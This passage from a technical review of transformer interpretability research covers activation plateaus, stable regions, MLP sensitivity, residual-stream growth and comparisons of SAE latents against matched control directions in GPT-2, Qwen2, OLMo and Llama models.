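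Heimersheim cautioned from the start that the plateau results "really just say 'GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution'", and that this happens to match a prediction of the theory. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones still differ from them in many other ways, any of which could be responsible for the plateaus.

### Stable regions in larger models

Both endpoints of a path can also be real activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B of two prompts, again at the last position after the first layer, and moved from A to B in a straight line. They ran the remaining layers on each mixture, with the first prompt as context, and measured

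d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F returns the activation after the last layer and α runs from 0 to 1. Dividing by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1. They used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from two families, OLMo and Qwen2, and sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books.

In trained models, the typical curve was flat near both ends and steep in the middle. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They also wrote a few pairs of prompts by hand. In one pair, both prompts describe a house at the end of a street, but one ends in "was very" and the other in "was in". Qwen2-0.5B's output jumped from one prediction to the other partway along the path. When one prompt described a cloud of "mist" and the other a cloud of "dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they took as a sign that both activations lie in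 the same region.

The ratio d(α)/d(1) is more informative than a plain distance because it compares the deviation with the gap between two outputs that real activations produce. If a mixture with α = 0.2 ends up at a ratio of 0.05, the network has moved it closer to A relative to that gap. The curve is flat at both ends, which shows that the network has not simply made all outputs alike. This looks like error correction, but the ratio describes the whole activation rather than any particular feature.

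Suppose A and B differ in one feature, which is 0 in A and 1 in B, and later neurons add an orthogonal signal of length 10 when that feature exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.2, the neurons add nothing, so the distance from A is 0.2. At α = 1, the distance is √(1² + 10²) = 10.05. The neurons have lowered the ratio of the two distances from 0.2 to 0.02 without removing any of the 0.2 change from the residual stream. Any network that turns a graded input into a discrete output can produce such a curve.

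In OLMo models with random initial weights, the curves were almost straight, and they became steeper in the middle as training progressed. The smaller OLMo model's curves stopped sharpening earlier than the larger one's, and in both families larger models had sharper curves. Janiak and colleagues also mapped two-dimensional slices through three real activations, colouring each point according to which of the three activations' outputs its own output resembled. The colours blended smoothly before training and later formed solid patches with increasingly sharp borders. In some slices, patches may have been splitting in two.

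This is evidence against the idea that any network with nonlinear functions would have such plateaus. The untrained model is not a perfect control, because transformers usually start with small weights, and this alone may make their layers close to linear. A model with its trained weights randomly shuffled would be a fairer comparison. The result also fits equally well whether the network learned to correct errors or to make sharper decisions.

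At least this early in the network, the regions could mostly separate tokens, though Janiak and colleagues suggest that they correspond to differences in meaning. Their larger analysis sorted prompt pairs by the steepest slope of the curve, which is 1 for a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs above 10 ended in different ones. Many of the same-token pairs had nothing else in common, such as fragments ending in "And when the" and "how much I am in the". After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still represents mainly the token itself, and the rest of the context came from the first prompt in every run. With the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where more context has reached the last position, the jump was smoother but still present.

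Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with a network's linear regions, or polytopes. A ReLU network computes a linear function as long as the same neurons are active, so its activation space divides into many regions where it is exactly linear. Qwen2 has smooth gates instead of ReLUs, but a gate's change of sign marks roughly the same kind of border. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B typically changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output usually jumped only once. They conclude that a stable region is much larger than a linear region and contains many of them.

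If so, the output stays nearly constant while many neurons switch on and off, and the flatness can't simply come from thresholds that the disturbance never reaches. The conclusion is plausible, but the count compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where the neurons switched. The input to the last layer also jumps, and many neurons may switch at that jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim later found that neuron borders in GPT-2 Large are more densely packed at the jump than elsewhere on the path.

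Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, using rotations instead of straight mixtures, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), a workshop version of the work, describes the regions only as "potentially contributing to error correction".

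### Chan's objection and Heimersheim's reply

Lawrence, the commenter who explained the results by correct behaviour and read-off along particular directions, is Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory that Heimersheim and Mendel were testing. His argument also applies to the synthetic starting points. Training doesn't reward stability around activations far from any text, so there is no reason to expect plateaus there. Chan regarded the results as a sanity check on the measuring technique, with little bearing on theories of superposition, because none of this requires superposition.

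Older work on image classifiers supports him. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise with 10 percent of the input's length to one layer's input in a trained VGG-19 network. The noise's relative size fell quickly over the following layers. They also cite experiments in which stability to noise improved along with performance on new data and was absent in networks trained on random data, as one would expect if stability comes with correct behaviour.

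Arora and colleagues prove that even a linear layer can weaken noise relative to the signal. Suppose a layer keeps 10 of 1,000 dimensions and the signal lies entirely in those 10. Noise spread evenly over all 1,000 keeps only √(10/1000) = 0.1 of its length, so noise that was 10 percent of the signal's size falls to 1 percent. The layer has no threshold and doesn't move its input to the nearest valid value, so noise within the 10 dimensions passes through at full size.

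A linear layer M responds to a push η with Mη, wherever the push starts. The response is proportional to the push and the same for real and synthetic activations, so linear read-off alone can't produce a jump at 40 degrees or a difference between starting points. Chan did not claim that the whole network is linear, but his assumption of correct behaviour then has to explain the main result. That assumption directly covers only the small differences between similar texts. A random rotation by 40 degrees probably leads to a vector that no text would produce, so something in the network has to extend the stability that far.

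Heimersheim accepted that his results could not distinguish a network in superposition from one without it. Correct behaviour does not explain how the network achieves its stability, and he considered three possibilities. First, the top answer might have a large enough lead to survive while the other probabilities shift, but he thought the KL divergence would reveal such a shift. Second, the late activations might change, but the conversion into predictions hides the change. Third, the layers in between might reduce the disturbance when the activation is familiar. He considered the third possibility the most likely, and the late-layer distances supported it.

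To test whether the conversion into predictions was responsible, he disturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. In the original experiment, pushes towards other real activations had changed the output sooner than random pushes, though he later doubted this result because of a problem with the baseline. The difference disappeared at the twelfth layer, but it should have remained if the conversion had caused it.

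This is good evidence that the difference between directions arises in the layers, but the test did not compare real and synthetic starting points. It also doesn't rule out an effect of the conversion, which Giglemiani and colleagues found makes the curves look flatter. Late-layer distances, which the conversion can't affect, also depend on the starting point, and this is stronger evidence for Heimersheim's view. Shinkle and Heimersheim later traced the plateaus mainly to the MLP layers.

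Chan's argument shows that plateaus are not evidence for superposition in particular, since a network without superposition would also benefit from them. It does not settle what mechanism produces them. Heimersheim then said that the results still require some kind of "error-correction" explanation, but error correction would require a feature's relative error to fall, and neither the plateaus nor the twelfth-layer test measures relative error.

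### Why a plateau cannot show feature-specific correction

Testing for feature-specific correction requires comparing directions, but measuring a plateau with random pushes shows only how the network responds to generic ones. The plateau would look the same if the network suppressed all small pushes equally, including those along its own features, or if it returned every disturbed activation to the nearest familiar one without treating features separately.

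A network that corrects errors should have a flat region even along a feature direction, because it removes small errors in features too. That region should just be shorter than in other directions. We would learn little from finding it unless we also knew how long the flat regions are in other directions and how much the feature normally changes.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that plateaus might reflect learned robustness rather than error correction. They add that a network could correct errors even if plateaus are the wrong sign to look for. For example, if a layer writes a clean copy of a feature but leaves the faulty one in the residual stream, the leftover error still makes the late-layer distance grow in proportion to the disturbance. The linear rise that Giglemiani and colleagues measured before the jump is equally compatible with this kind of correction and with no correction.

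## Which parts of the network produce the flat regions

Heimersheim suspected that the layers between a disturbance and the output were reducing the disturbance. In 2025 he and Matthew Shinkle looked for the parts responsible in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. *Activation plateaus* traced the flat regions mainly to the MLPs. It is less clear that the MLPs correct anything there, and some of the study's measurements are evidence against this.

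### From one last word to another

Shinkle and Heimersheim used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The two runs therefore differ only at the last position. At an early layer, the researchers moved the last position's activation step by step from one prompt's value to the other's. They ran the remaining layers on each intermediate vector, recorded the result x and calculated a relative distance,

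d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where A and B are the results for the two unaltered prompts at the same place in the network. The distance is 0 at A, 1 at B and 0.5 at any point equally far from both. It does not change if a layer multiplies everything by 0.5, so simple shrinkage cannot pass for a plateau. The intermediate vectors came from rotating one activation towards the other while gradually adjusting the length, because a straight line between two long vectors passes through shorter ones.

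For some pairs, d stayed near 0, jumped partway along the path and then stayed near 1. The jump became sharper with every layer the activation passed through. It also became sharper when the researchers started the path at an earlier layer and still recorded at the last one. When they fixed the number of layers between the two points, plateaus appeared whichever layer they started from, although early layers sharpened them more than late ones. So no single layer produces the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later relied on these results when they compared feature directions with other directions. They disturbed layer 2 and measured at the second-to-last layer to put as many layers as possible in between while avoiding the last one, which is known to behave atypically.

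Nonaka suggests that continuity might also explain why more layers give larger plateaus, because every neighbourhood within tolerance at one layer has a corresponding neighbourhood one layer earlier. But the earlier neighbourhood may be smaller. If every layer doubles deviations, a tolerance of 1 at the output allows a deviation of only 1/1024 ten layers earlier. The sharpening in GPT-2 Large must therefore come from something its layers have learned to do.

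For other pairs, d rose in a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues list several such pairs for Qwen2-0.5B besides "mist" and "dust". In one, a hiker admires "the breathtaking" or "the spectacular" view, and in another, students flip through "pages of" or "pages in" a book. But the curve jumped for a pair in which a woman picks up the phone "to call her" or "to call him". "Her" and "him" are at least as close in meaning as "of" and "in", so similarity of meaning doesn't reliably predict whether the curve will jump. The model's next-token predictions may matter more, since its top prediction was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker, perhaps because these models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

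The curve can be straight whether the network preserves the difference between "mist" and "dust" as information or removes nearly all of it as noise. The formula measures distances relative to the whole gap between the two, so d would still rise in a straight line if later layers shrank that gap a hundredfold. We could distinguish these cases only by measuring the absolute distances.

### Freezing one part at a time

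Shinkle and Heimersheim froze attention and the MLPs in turn to separate their effects. At every layer, they replaced the attention output at each step of the path with its average over all steps. This changed the curves little. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared completely.

The plateaus therefore depend on MLP outputs that vary along the path, and this variation is largely enough to produce them. Softmax isn't the main cause here, although it can create flat stretches in principle. But this set-up limits attention's effect. The disturbance is at the last position, which no other position can attend to, so it can change attention only through that position's own query, key and value. Attention might matter more if the disturbance were at an earlier position, which later positions can attend to.

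Freezing the MLP outputs also removes much more than error correction. Only the original difference, carried by the residual stream, and attention's response to it still vary along the path. If that response is modest, the curve will be nearly straight whether the MLPs had been cancelling small deviations from A or writing new content that sets A apart from B. The test therefore locates the nonlinearity but doesn't show whether it restores a feature's value.

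The researchers also repeated the interpolation without LayerNorm, using a version of GPT-2 Large in which Baroni and colleagues had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation and then fine-tuned the model to recover its performance. The curves were almost identical, with slightly less sharp plateaus. But this model inherited its weights from one that had LayerNorm, so a network trained without it from the start might work differently. The plateaus can survive without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in the ordinary model. Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that the residual stream vector becomes shorter near the jump, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive there for a purely geometric reason. A sideways push of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 5 by 11.3 degrees.

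### Sensitivity at the boundary

A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output entry changes per small change in each input entry. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed it for every MLP at each step of the path and summarised it by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm peaked where d jumped. The peak was narrower in deeper layers because most of the points had already moved close to A or B in relative distance, which left only a few in the sensitive zone. The narrower peak therefore doesn't mean that deeper layers have sharper thresholds.

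They also counted how many neurons changed the sign of their output between one step and the next. They divided this count by the distance the MLP's input had moved, because the input moves further per step at the jump and would cross more thresholds there anyway. The number of sign changes per unit of distance still rose moderately at the jump, at about the same place in every layer, but it did not rise for the pair without a plateau. This links the boundary to the neurons' thresholds, which we would expect whether the network rounds values or makes a decision.

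### How shallow curves add up

Shinkle and Heimersheim explain the plateaus as the combined effect of many layers. Each MLP is somewhat more sensitive in the middle of the path than near the ends, and these sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer. They illustrate this by applying the same shallow S-shaped curve many times, though the curves of real layers probably vary.

A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let each layer change a number t between 0 and 1 into

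t − 0.2 · t(1 − t)(1 − 2t).

The values 0, 0.5 and 1 do not change. Values below 0.5 move a little towards 0, and values above it move towards 1. One layer changes 0.2 only to 0.18, and a graph of the function looks almost like a straight line.

| Starting value | After 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.085 |
| 0.6 | 0.610 | 0.737 | 0.915 |
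| 0.8 | 0.819 | 0.952 | 0.994 |

Two points that start at 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.83 apart after twenty layers. Each layer multiplies deviations by about 0.8 near the ends and by up to 1.1 in the middle.

If t is the value of a feature whose valid values are 0 and 1, these layers correct errors, because the relative error falls from 0.2 to 0.006 while the gap between the valid values stays the same. The experiment, however, measures the relative distance of a whole activation. As with the stable regions in Qwen2 and OLMo, this distance can also fall because later layers write new content that moves A and B apart, even though the whole error remains in the stream.

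Judging by the Jacobians, the MLPs seem more likely to be writing new content than correcting errors. A layer adds its MLP's output to the stream, so it multiplies a small deviation by 1 plus the MLP's slope. Where the MLP barely responds, the deviation passes through almost unchanged. To shrink the deviation to a tenth, the MLP needs a slope of −0.9, so it must be quite sensitive on the plateau. The three-neuron correction layer described earlier has a slope of −0.9 near both valid values and +0.9 between 0.25 and 0.75, so its sensitivity is equally large along the whole path, with no peak at the boundary. In the S-shaped example, the layer's own contribution has a slope of −0.2 at the ends and only +0.1 in the middle. The MLPs in GPT-2 Large showed the opposite pattern, with low sensitivity on the plateaus and high sensitivity at the jump. This is what one would expect if they write something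 new when the activation crosses from one side to the other.

This argument is not conclusive, because the Frobenius norm combines all input and output directions. The MLP could correct deviations along the path on the plateau while larger responses in other directions dominate the norm. Shinkle and Heimersheim themselves suggest measuring the sensitivity along the path. The sign of the response would be particularly informative, since a correcting MLP has to oppose the deviation. Reporting ‖x − A‖ and ‖A − B‖ separately at each layer would also show whether the deviation shrinks or the gap grows.

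### Errors that fade because the stream grows

New content can make an old error less important, even when the new content is the same for both prompts. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of the stream in GPT2-XL increases by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or 4.9-fold in total. An error that makes up 10 percent of the stream's length at layer 5 would make up only about 2 percent at layer 41, even if no layer changed the error. Most of the other models in the comparison also showed periods of exponential growth, but the length grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small and decreased in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

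Some growth is almost unavoidable when layers keep adding vectors to a sum. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives that the sum of L independent contributions, each of length 1, has a length of about √L, or about 6 for 36 contributions. The sum grows faster, roughly in proportion to the number of layers, when the contributions point the same way as the sum. In experiments for *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the sum in standard networks was up to 120 times as long as in a design meant to avoid this growth.

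A growing stream is also harder for late layers to change. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each layer's output with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. If GPT-2 Large behaves similarly, this could explain why its late layers sharpen plateaus less than its early ones do.

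Growth reduces the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed activations, and it reduces the error's share of LayerNorm's output. But if the layers add the same vector to x, A and B, the distances between them do not change, and neither does d. So only growth that separates A from B can produce the plateaus that Shinkle and Heimersheim measured.

Growth can also help correct errors. Suppose a feature has valid values 0 and 1, and later layers write another 5 along its direction when it is present but write nothing in response to a stray 0.2. The valid values are now 0 and 6, so the relative error of the absent feature has fallen from 0.2 to 0.2/6, or about 0.03, even though the 0.2 is still there. If the layers write the 5 in a different direction, the new copy is clean, but the original feature keeps its relative error of 0.2 and only becomes a smaller part of the total activation.

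*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* suggests something similar, as a guess, which is that networks let old information fade by writing new information as longer vectors, and amplify the few things that later layers still need. Subtracting the old information instead should be difficult, because LayerNorm hides the stream's length, so a layer cannot tell exactly how large a vector to subtract. This is a good argument against perfect deletion but a weaker one against correction, since a layer that subtracts 20 percent too little still removes 80 percent of an error. The falling lengths in some models also suggest that networks can learn to cancel part of the stream.

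The architecture doesn't rule this out either. According to *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026), the disturbance that the residual stream carries forward is only one term of the total response, and the other terms can cancel it.

### Funnels and attractors

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of whole layers, including the residual connection, for three recent models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They multiplied these Jacobians to estimate how a tiny disturbance at the input would affect the end of the network, and summarised the result by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together.

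Training produces most of this concentration. The effective rank across all layers of OLMo 3 7B was about 326 with random initial weights and 42 after training. But the untrained model is a weak baseline for plateau experiments. Beyond its first layer, the eigenvalues of its Jacobians were close to 1, so each layer passed a disturbance on almost unchanged. This supports the suspicion that Janiak and colleagues' untrained OLMo models produced straight curves only because their layers do so little before training.

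Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the end in Llama. The effective rank doesn't establish this, because it depends on how unequal the responses are, not on whether any of them fade. If a network amplified seven directions 300-fold and left the other 4,089 at their original size, its effective rank would be 7.6. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, only 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues were larger than 1 in size, which suggests shrinkage. But such matrices can lengthen some inputs even when all their eigenvalues are smaller than 1. For example, a layer that turns (u, v) into (0.9u + 10v, 0.9v) has two eigenvalues of 0.9 but makes a push along v about ten times longer.

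The funnel does matter for experiments with random directions, for the same geometric reason that reading only a few directions matters. If seven directions in 4,096 dimensions respond equally strongly and the rest hardly at all, a random push has only about 4 percent of the effect of an equally long push along one of the seven. But the linear description holds only for tiny disturbances. Fernando and Guitchounts also computed each Jacobian as if the text contained a single token, which leaves out attention between positions.

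*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, looked for attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a disturbance. The researchers laid a grid over the plane spanned by the two directions along which Llama 3.1 8B's activations vary most, then replaced the model's activation with points from the grid. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activation tended to return close to its undisturbed path. After replacements at layer 0, it often ended up far away, and the effect at layer 31 was even more drastic. The researchers describe the return as a possible form of self-correction.

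The evidence is thin, because Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the undisturbed path for only one prompt, viewed the recovery in two of 4,096 dimensions and had no untrained network for comparison. The growth of the stream could also make activations appear to recover. If the next few layers write a lot of content that barely depends on the replaced activation, they move all starting points in the same direction and leave them relatively close together. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that replacing activations in this way may not show how the model reacts to subtler changes, and they suggest swapping activations between inputs. That would also test whether the model keeps the paths of different prompts separate.

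A general tendency to return activations to familiar values could also explain the jump in GPT-2 Large, since a vector halfway between two real activations may resemble neither. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier studies that suggest different explanations of the boundary. Novak and colleagues (2018) found that networks are less sensitive near their training data, so sensitivity might peak where the path leaves the familiar activations. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers magnify the space around the boundaries between their categories, which suggests that the peak marks a distinction the network has learned. A direct path from "big" to "in" could leave the familiar activations and cross a learned boundary at about the same place. A series of real activations leading gradually from one to the other would stay within the familiar range, so a jump that persisted there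 would be evidence for a learned distinction.

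## Candidate feature directions against matched controls

To test whether a network treats its features differently, experimenters push its activations along a direction that might be a feature, push them equally far along a control direction, and compare the responses. The result depends heavily on the control. Real activations may vary more along one direction than the other, or one push may remove more of the original activation. Either difference can change the response, whether or not the network corrects errors.

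### Three findings from 2024

Jack Lindsey reported one of the first such comparisons in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On texts where a latent was active, setting its strength to zero or doubling it raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Lindsey called the results preliminary and concluded that the latents are "levers" for influencing the output.

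Removing a latent had a much larger effect than doubling it, although both move the activation by the same distance. We would expect this from a network that corrects features with valid values 0 and 1. The three-neuron correction layer described earlier leaves a removed feature at the valid value 0 but brings a doubled one back from 2 to 1.1. However, a neuron whose output levels off would also respond less to doubling. LayerNorm also reduces the effect of doubling, because doubling a latent usually lengthens the activation, and LayerNorm then scales the whole activation down. Only one layer followed the change in Lindsey's experiment, so the gradual flattening that Shinkle and Heimersheim later saw across many layers had little opportunity to develop.

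An SAE's reconstruction always differs a little from the true activation. Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence, about two to four and a half times as much as replacing the activations with random vectors at the same distance from the originals, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. If the latents were the model's features and the reconstruction error were just noise, the two replacements should have had about the same effect.

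Instead of an SAE, Heimersheim and Mendel used what they called "poor man's feature directions". They moved an activation in GPT-2 small towards the activation of an unrelated text, and for comparison towards a synthetic activation with matching mean and covariance. The output changed sooner when they moved towards the real activation. In their explanation, two real activations differ in only a couple of hundred features, so the push is concentrated on these and crosses the correction thresholds sooner than a push spread over thousands of features.

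They expected a push along a single feature to cross even sooner. If so, features would be local maxima of sensitivity, and one could search for them without an SAE. As a first check, they blended a direction towards a real activation with two random directions, and the unblended direction was the most sensitive. But two random directions cover very little of a 768-dimensional space. They also point out that if the direction towards a real activation consists of about a hundred features, there should be about a hundred dimensions in which it is not a local maximum.

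### Why uniform noise is a weak control

Lindsey and Gurnee both used isotropic noise, which favours no direction, as a control. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and the network probably responds more to those high-variance directions. An SAE learns to rebuild real activations, so its latents will tend to lie along the same directions even if none of them is a feature that the network uses. Both researchers warned of this problem, and Lindsey also tried a stronger control.

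A small example shows how much the choice of control can matter. In a space with 100 dimensions, activations have a variance of 100 along ten dimensions and 1 along the other 90. The later layers multiply changes along the ten by 3 and leave the rest as they are. An isotropic push of length 1 has, on average, a tenth of its squared length in those ten dimensions, so its squared response averages 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8. A push of the same length with the same covariance as the activations has 92 percent of its squared length there, so its squared response averages 8.3. For small disturbances, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so it would be 4.6 times as large for the matched push. This gap is as large as the biggest one Gurnee found, although the example contains no features, thresholds or correction.

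Random directions are also a weak baseline for other measures. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features* compares SAE latents with random directions using the local learning coefficient, a quantity from Bayesian learning theory. A commenter on that work expected the random baseline to be weak and recommended using linear combinations of latents, or directions towards other activations.

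### Directions that subtract the original activation

Heimersheim and Mendel had avoided isotropic noise, but *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* identifies another problem in their comparison. A direction from the activation x towards another activation r is r − x, and a step along it gives

x + t(r − x) = (1 − t)x + t·r.

Halfway through the push, every feature that only x has is at half strength. The response may therefore come from what the push removes, and Lindsey's result suggests that removing features has a particularly strong effect. Pushing along an inactive SAE latent doesn't remove any such features, so the two pushes are not comparable.

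Lee and Heimersheim therefore compared five kinds of direction, scaling each direction to length 1 before adding a multiple of it to x. In the formulas below, g is isotropic noise, r is a real activation from another text, and c is a synthetic activation drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

| Direction | Formula | Subtracts x |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | g | no |
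| Towards a synthetic activation | c − x | yes |
| Towards a real activation | r − x | yes |
| Between two synthetic activations | c₁ − c₂ | no |
| Between two real activations (random-difference direction) | r₁ − r₂ | no |

If an activation is a constant vector plus a sum of feature directions, the constant cancels in r₁ − r₂, leaving a weighted sum of feature directions in which roughly half the weights are negative. A random-difference direction therefore combines many feature directions rather than being a single one. It also has the same covariance as real activations, up to a constant factor.

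The experiment changed GPT-2 small's activations after the sixth of its twelve layers, at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens (about 2 million tokens). The pushes were up to 101 long, compared with an average distance of 82 between two real activations at that layer. Repeating the baseline comparison with 15 million tokens gave the same result.

On average, directions that subtract x changed the predictions more than those that don't, and isotropic noise changed them least. Pushes towards real activations again had more effect than pushes towards synthetic ones. But the effects of r₁ − r₂ and c₁ − c₂ hardly differed. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the subtraction had probably influenced the earlier result, and Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 post saying he had become less confident in it.

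Subtracting x can't fully explain the difference, because r − x and c − x both do it. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the difference when they rotated the activation, and a rotation removes the part of a direction parallel to x. A push along r − x ends at an activation that the network can process, while a push along c − x ends at a vector that no text produces. A push along r₁ − r₂ starting from x doesn't lead to a real activation either, which may be why its advantage disappears. On this reading, the 2024 result is more about moving between familiar activations than about feature directions.

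A linear network would also produce the vanishing gap. If the later layers respond to a push d with Jd for a fixed matrix J, the average squared response depends only on the covariance of the pushes, and r₁ − r₂ and c₁ − c₂ have the same covariance. But the vanishing gap is weak evidence against feature-specific correction. If 100 of 20,000 features are active, as Heimersheim and Mendel estimate, and each has strength 1, the difference between two activations has a length of about √200, or 14. A push of half that length along this difference raises 100 absent features to 0.5. But any push of length 7 in 768 dimensions also changes the readings of all the other features by about 7/√768 = 0.25, so around 500 of the 20,000 exceed 0.5 through interference alone. About 600 features would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.5 for r₁ − r₂, compared with 500 for c₁ − c₂, and the experiment could easily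 miss such a small difference.

A push along a single feature's direction reaches 0.5 at a length of 0.5, about a fourteenth of the distance. The theory's prediction is therefore much clearer for individual features than for differences between activations, provided the experimenter can find such a feature.

### SAE latents and SAE errors

SAE latents were the obvious candidates. However, Heimersheim and Mendel worried that an SAE might find a concept because it is frequent in the SAE's training text, even if the model doesn't use it. This was a reason to want a test that doesn't depend on that text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* later gave the worry some support by showing that, in many settings, SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability metrics as SAEs fitted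 to trained transformers.

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along SAE latents that were not active in the surrounding text. All of these latents had more effect than isotropic noise, as Lindsey had found. Latents from sparser SAEs, which use fewer latents per activation on average, had larger effects, and only some SAEs' latents had more effect than the control, c₁ − c₂, while others had less.

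In a longer write-up of the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) mentions that the latents of sparser SAEs may simply align better with the directions along which activations vary most, which would be less interesting than if they came closer to the model's true features. An SAE that may use only a few latents per activation has to use them for whatever accounts for most of that activation. Matching the control to the overall covariance of activations doesn't remove this effect, because a single latent can lie along a direction with far more variance than the average c₁ − c₂. Removing it would require matching each latent with a control of equal variance.

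Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of only rebuilding its activations. Among three SAEs that each used about 30 latents per activation, the latents of the purely end-to-end one had the least effect. This is surprising, because one would expect latents trained this way to be closer to what the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions and so resemble isotropic noise more. The comparison may be unfair, since an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same number of latents.

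The errors of ordinary SAEs no longer looked pathological under the new controls. After the sixth layer, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the predictions about as much as an equally large change along c₁ − c₂. In other layers, it sometimes changed them more and sometimes less. SAE errors are not isotropic. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector. Some of the error is therefore probably content of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so replacing x with its reconstruction removes that content. If so, even a change along c₁ − c₂ is not a fully matched control, because it does not remove specific content.

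By contrast, the errors of end-to-end SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. Such an SAE learns to make errors that don't affect the predictions, so it finds directions with long flat regions. This flatness comes from how the SAE was trained, so it is weak evidence about whether the network corrects errors along those directions.

Most of these comparisons use averages over 2 million tokens, and averaging hides the shape of a plateau. If every individual curve is flat and then jumps by the same amount, and the jumps are spread evenly over lengths from 20 to 60, the average rises in a straight line between those lengths. A direction with a higher average might make the network jump sooner or make every jump larger. Lee and Heimersheim also looked at some individual curves, where differences between real or synthetic activations still generally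 had more effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear. Daniel Lee adds that for short pushes, the distance after the last layer grew in proportion to the push's length. The average response to short pushes thus shows no sign of a threshold, although an error that stays in the residual stream would also contribute a linear rise.

### Targets assembled from latents

If the network responds to combinations of features, a push towards a synthetic activation made of SAE latents should work as well as a push towards a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They started from real activations after the first layer and made 1,000 pushes towards each kind of target. Their synthetic targets were the two kinds of latent combination from their plateau experiment and, in an appendix, a third made of latents chosen at random, regardless of how often each is active.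 For every push, they recorded where the late-layer distance rose most steeply.

| Target | Average length at steepest rise | Average share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Synthetic activation from a normal distribution | 26.2 | 65% |
| Latents chosen at random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Latents matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Latents matched for frequency and angles | 21.7 | 56% |

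When steps along the path were measured by length, the targets with matched angles came closest to real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that an activation is an unstructured bag of latents. But the angles also affect how far the target is from the starting point, and a step of a given length covers a smaller share of the path to a more distant target. When the researchers divided each path into 100 equal steps regardless of its length, most of the advantage disappeared. They write that frequency matters in this version, yet in their table the randomly chosen latents came slightly closer to real activations than either matched kind. This comparison is therefore weak evidence for structure among the latents. Their plateau experiment is better evidence, because none of the latent combinations had surroundings as flat as those of real activations.

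All five directions lead from x to a target and so subtract x, which makes the comparison within the table fair in this respect. The jump comes earlier for latents than for the normal distribution, a little past halfway instead of almost two thirds of the way. The network seems to treat a combination of latents as a competing input sooner than it does an arbitrary vector, but this doesn't show that it responds to any individual latent.

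### Directions chosen for their effect

One can also start from the response and look for the direction. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduce a method known by the acronym MELBO. It adds a vector θ of fixed length R to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts θ by gradient ascent to change a later layer as much as possible. For a single activation a, it maximises

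‖F(a + θ) − F(a)‖ subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where F gives the later activation. In practice, the method combines the changes at many token positions and prompts. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researcher can force each new one to be perpendicular to those already found.

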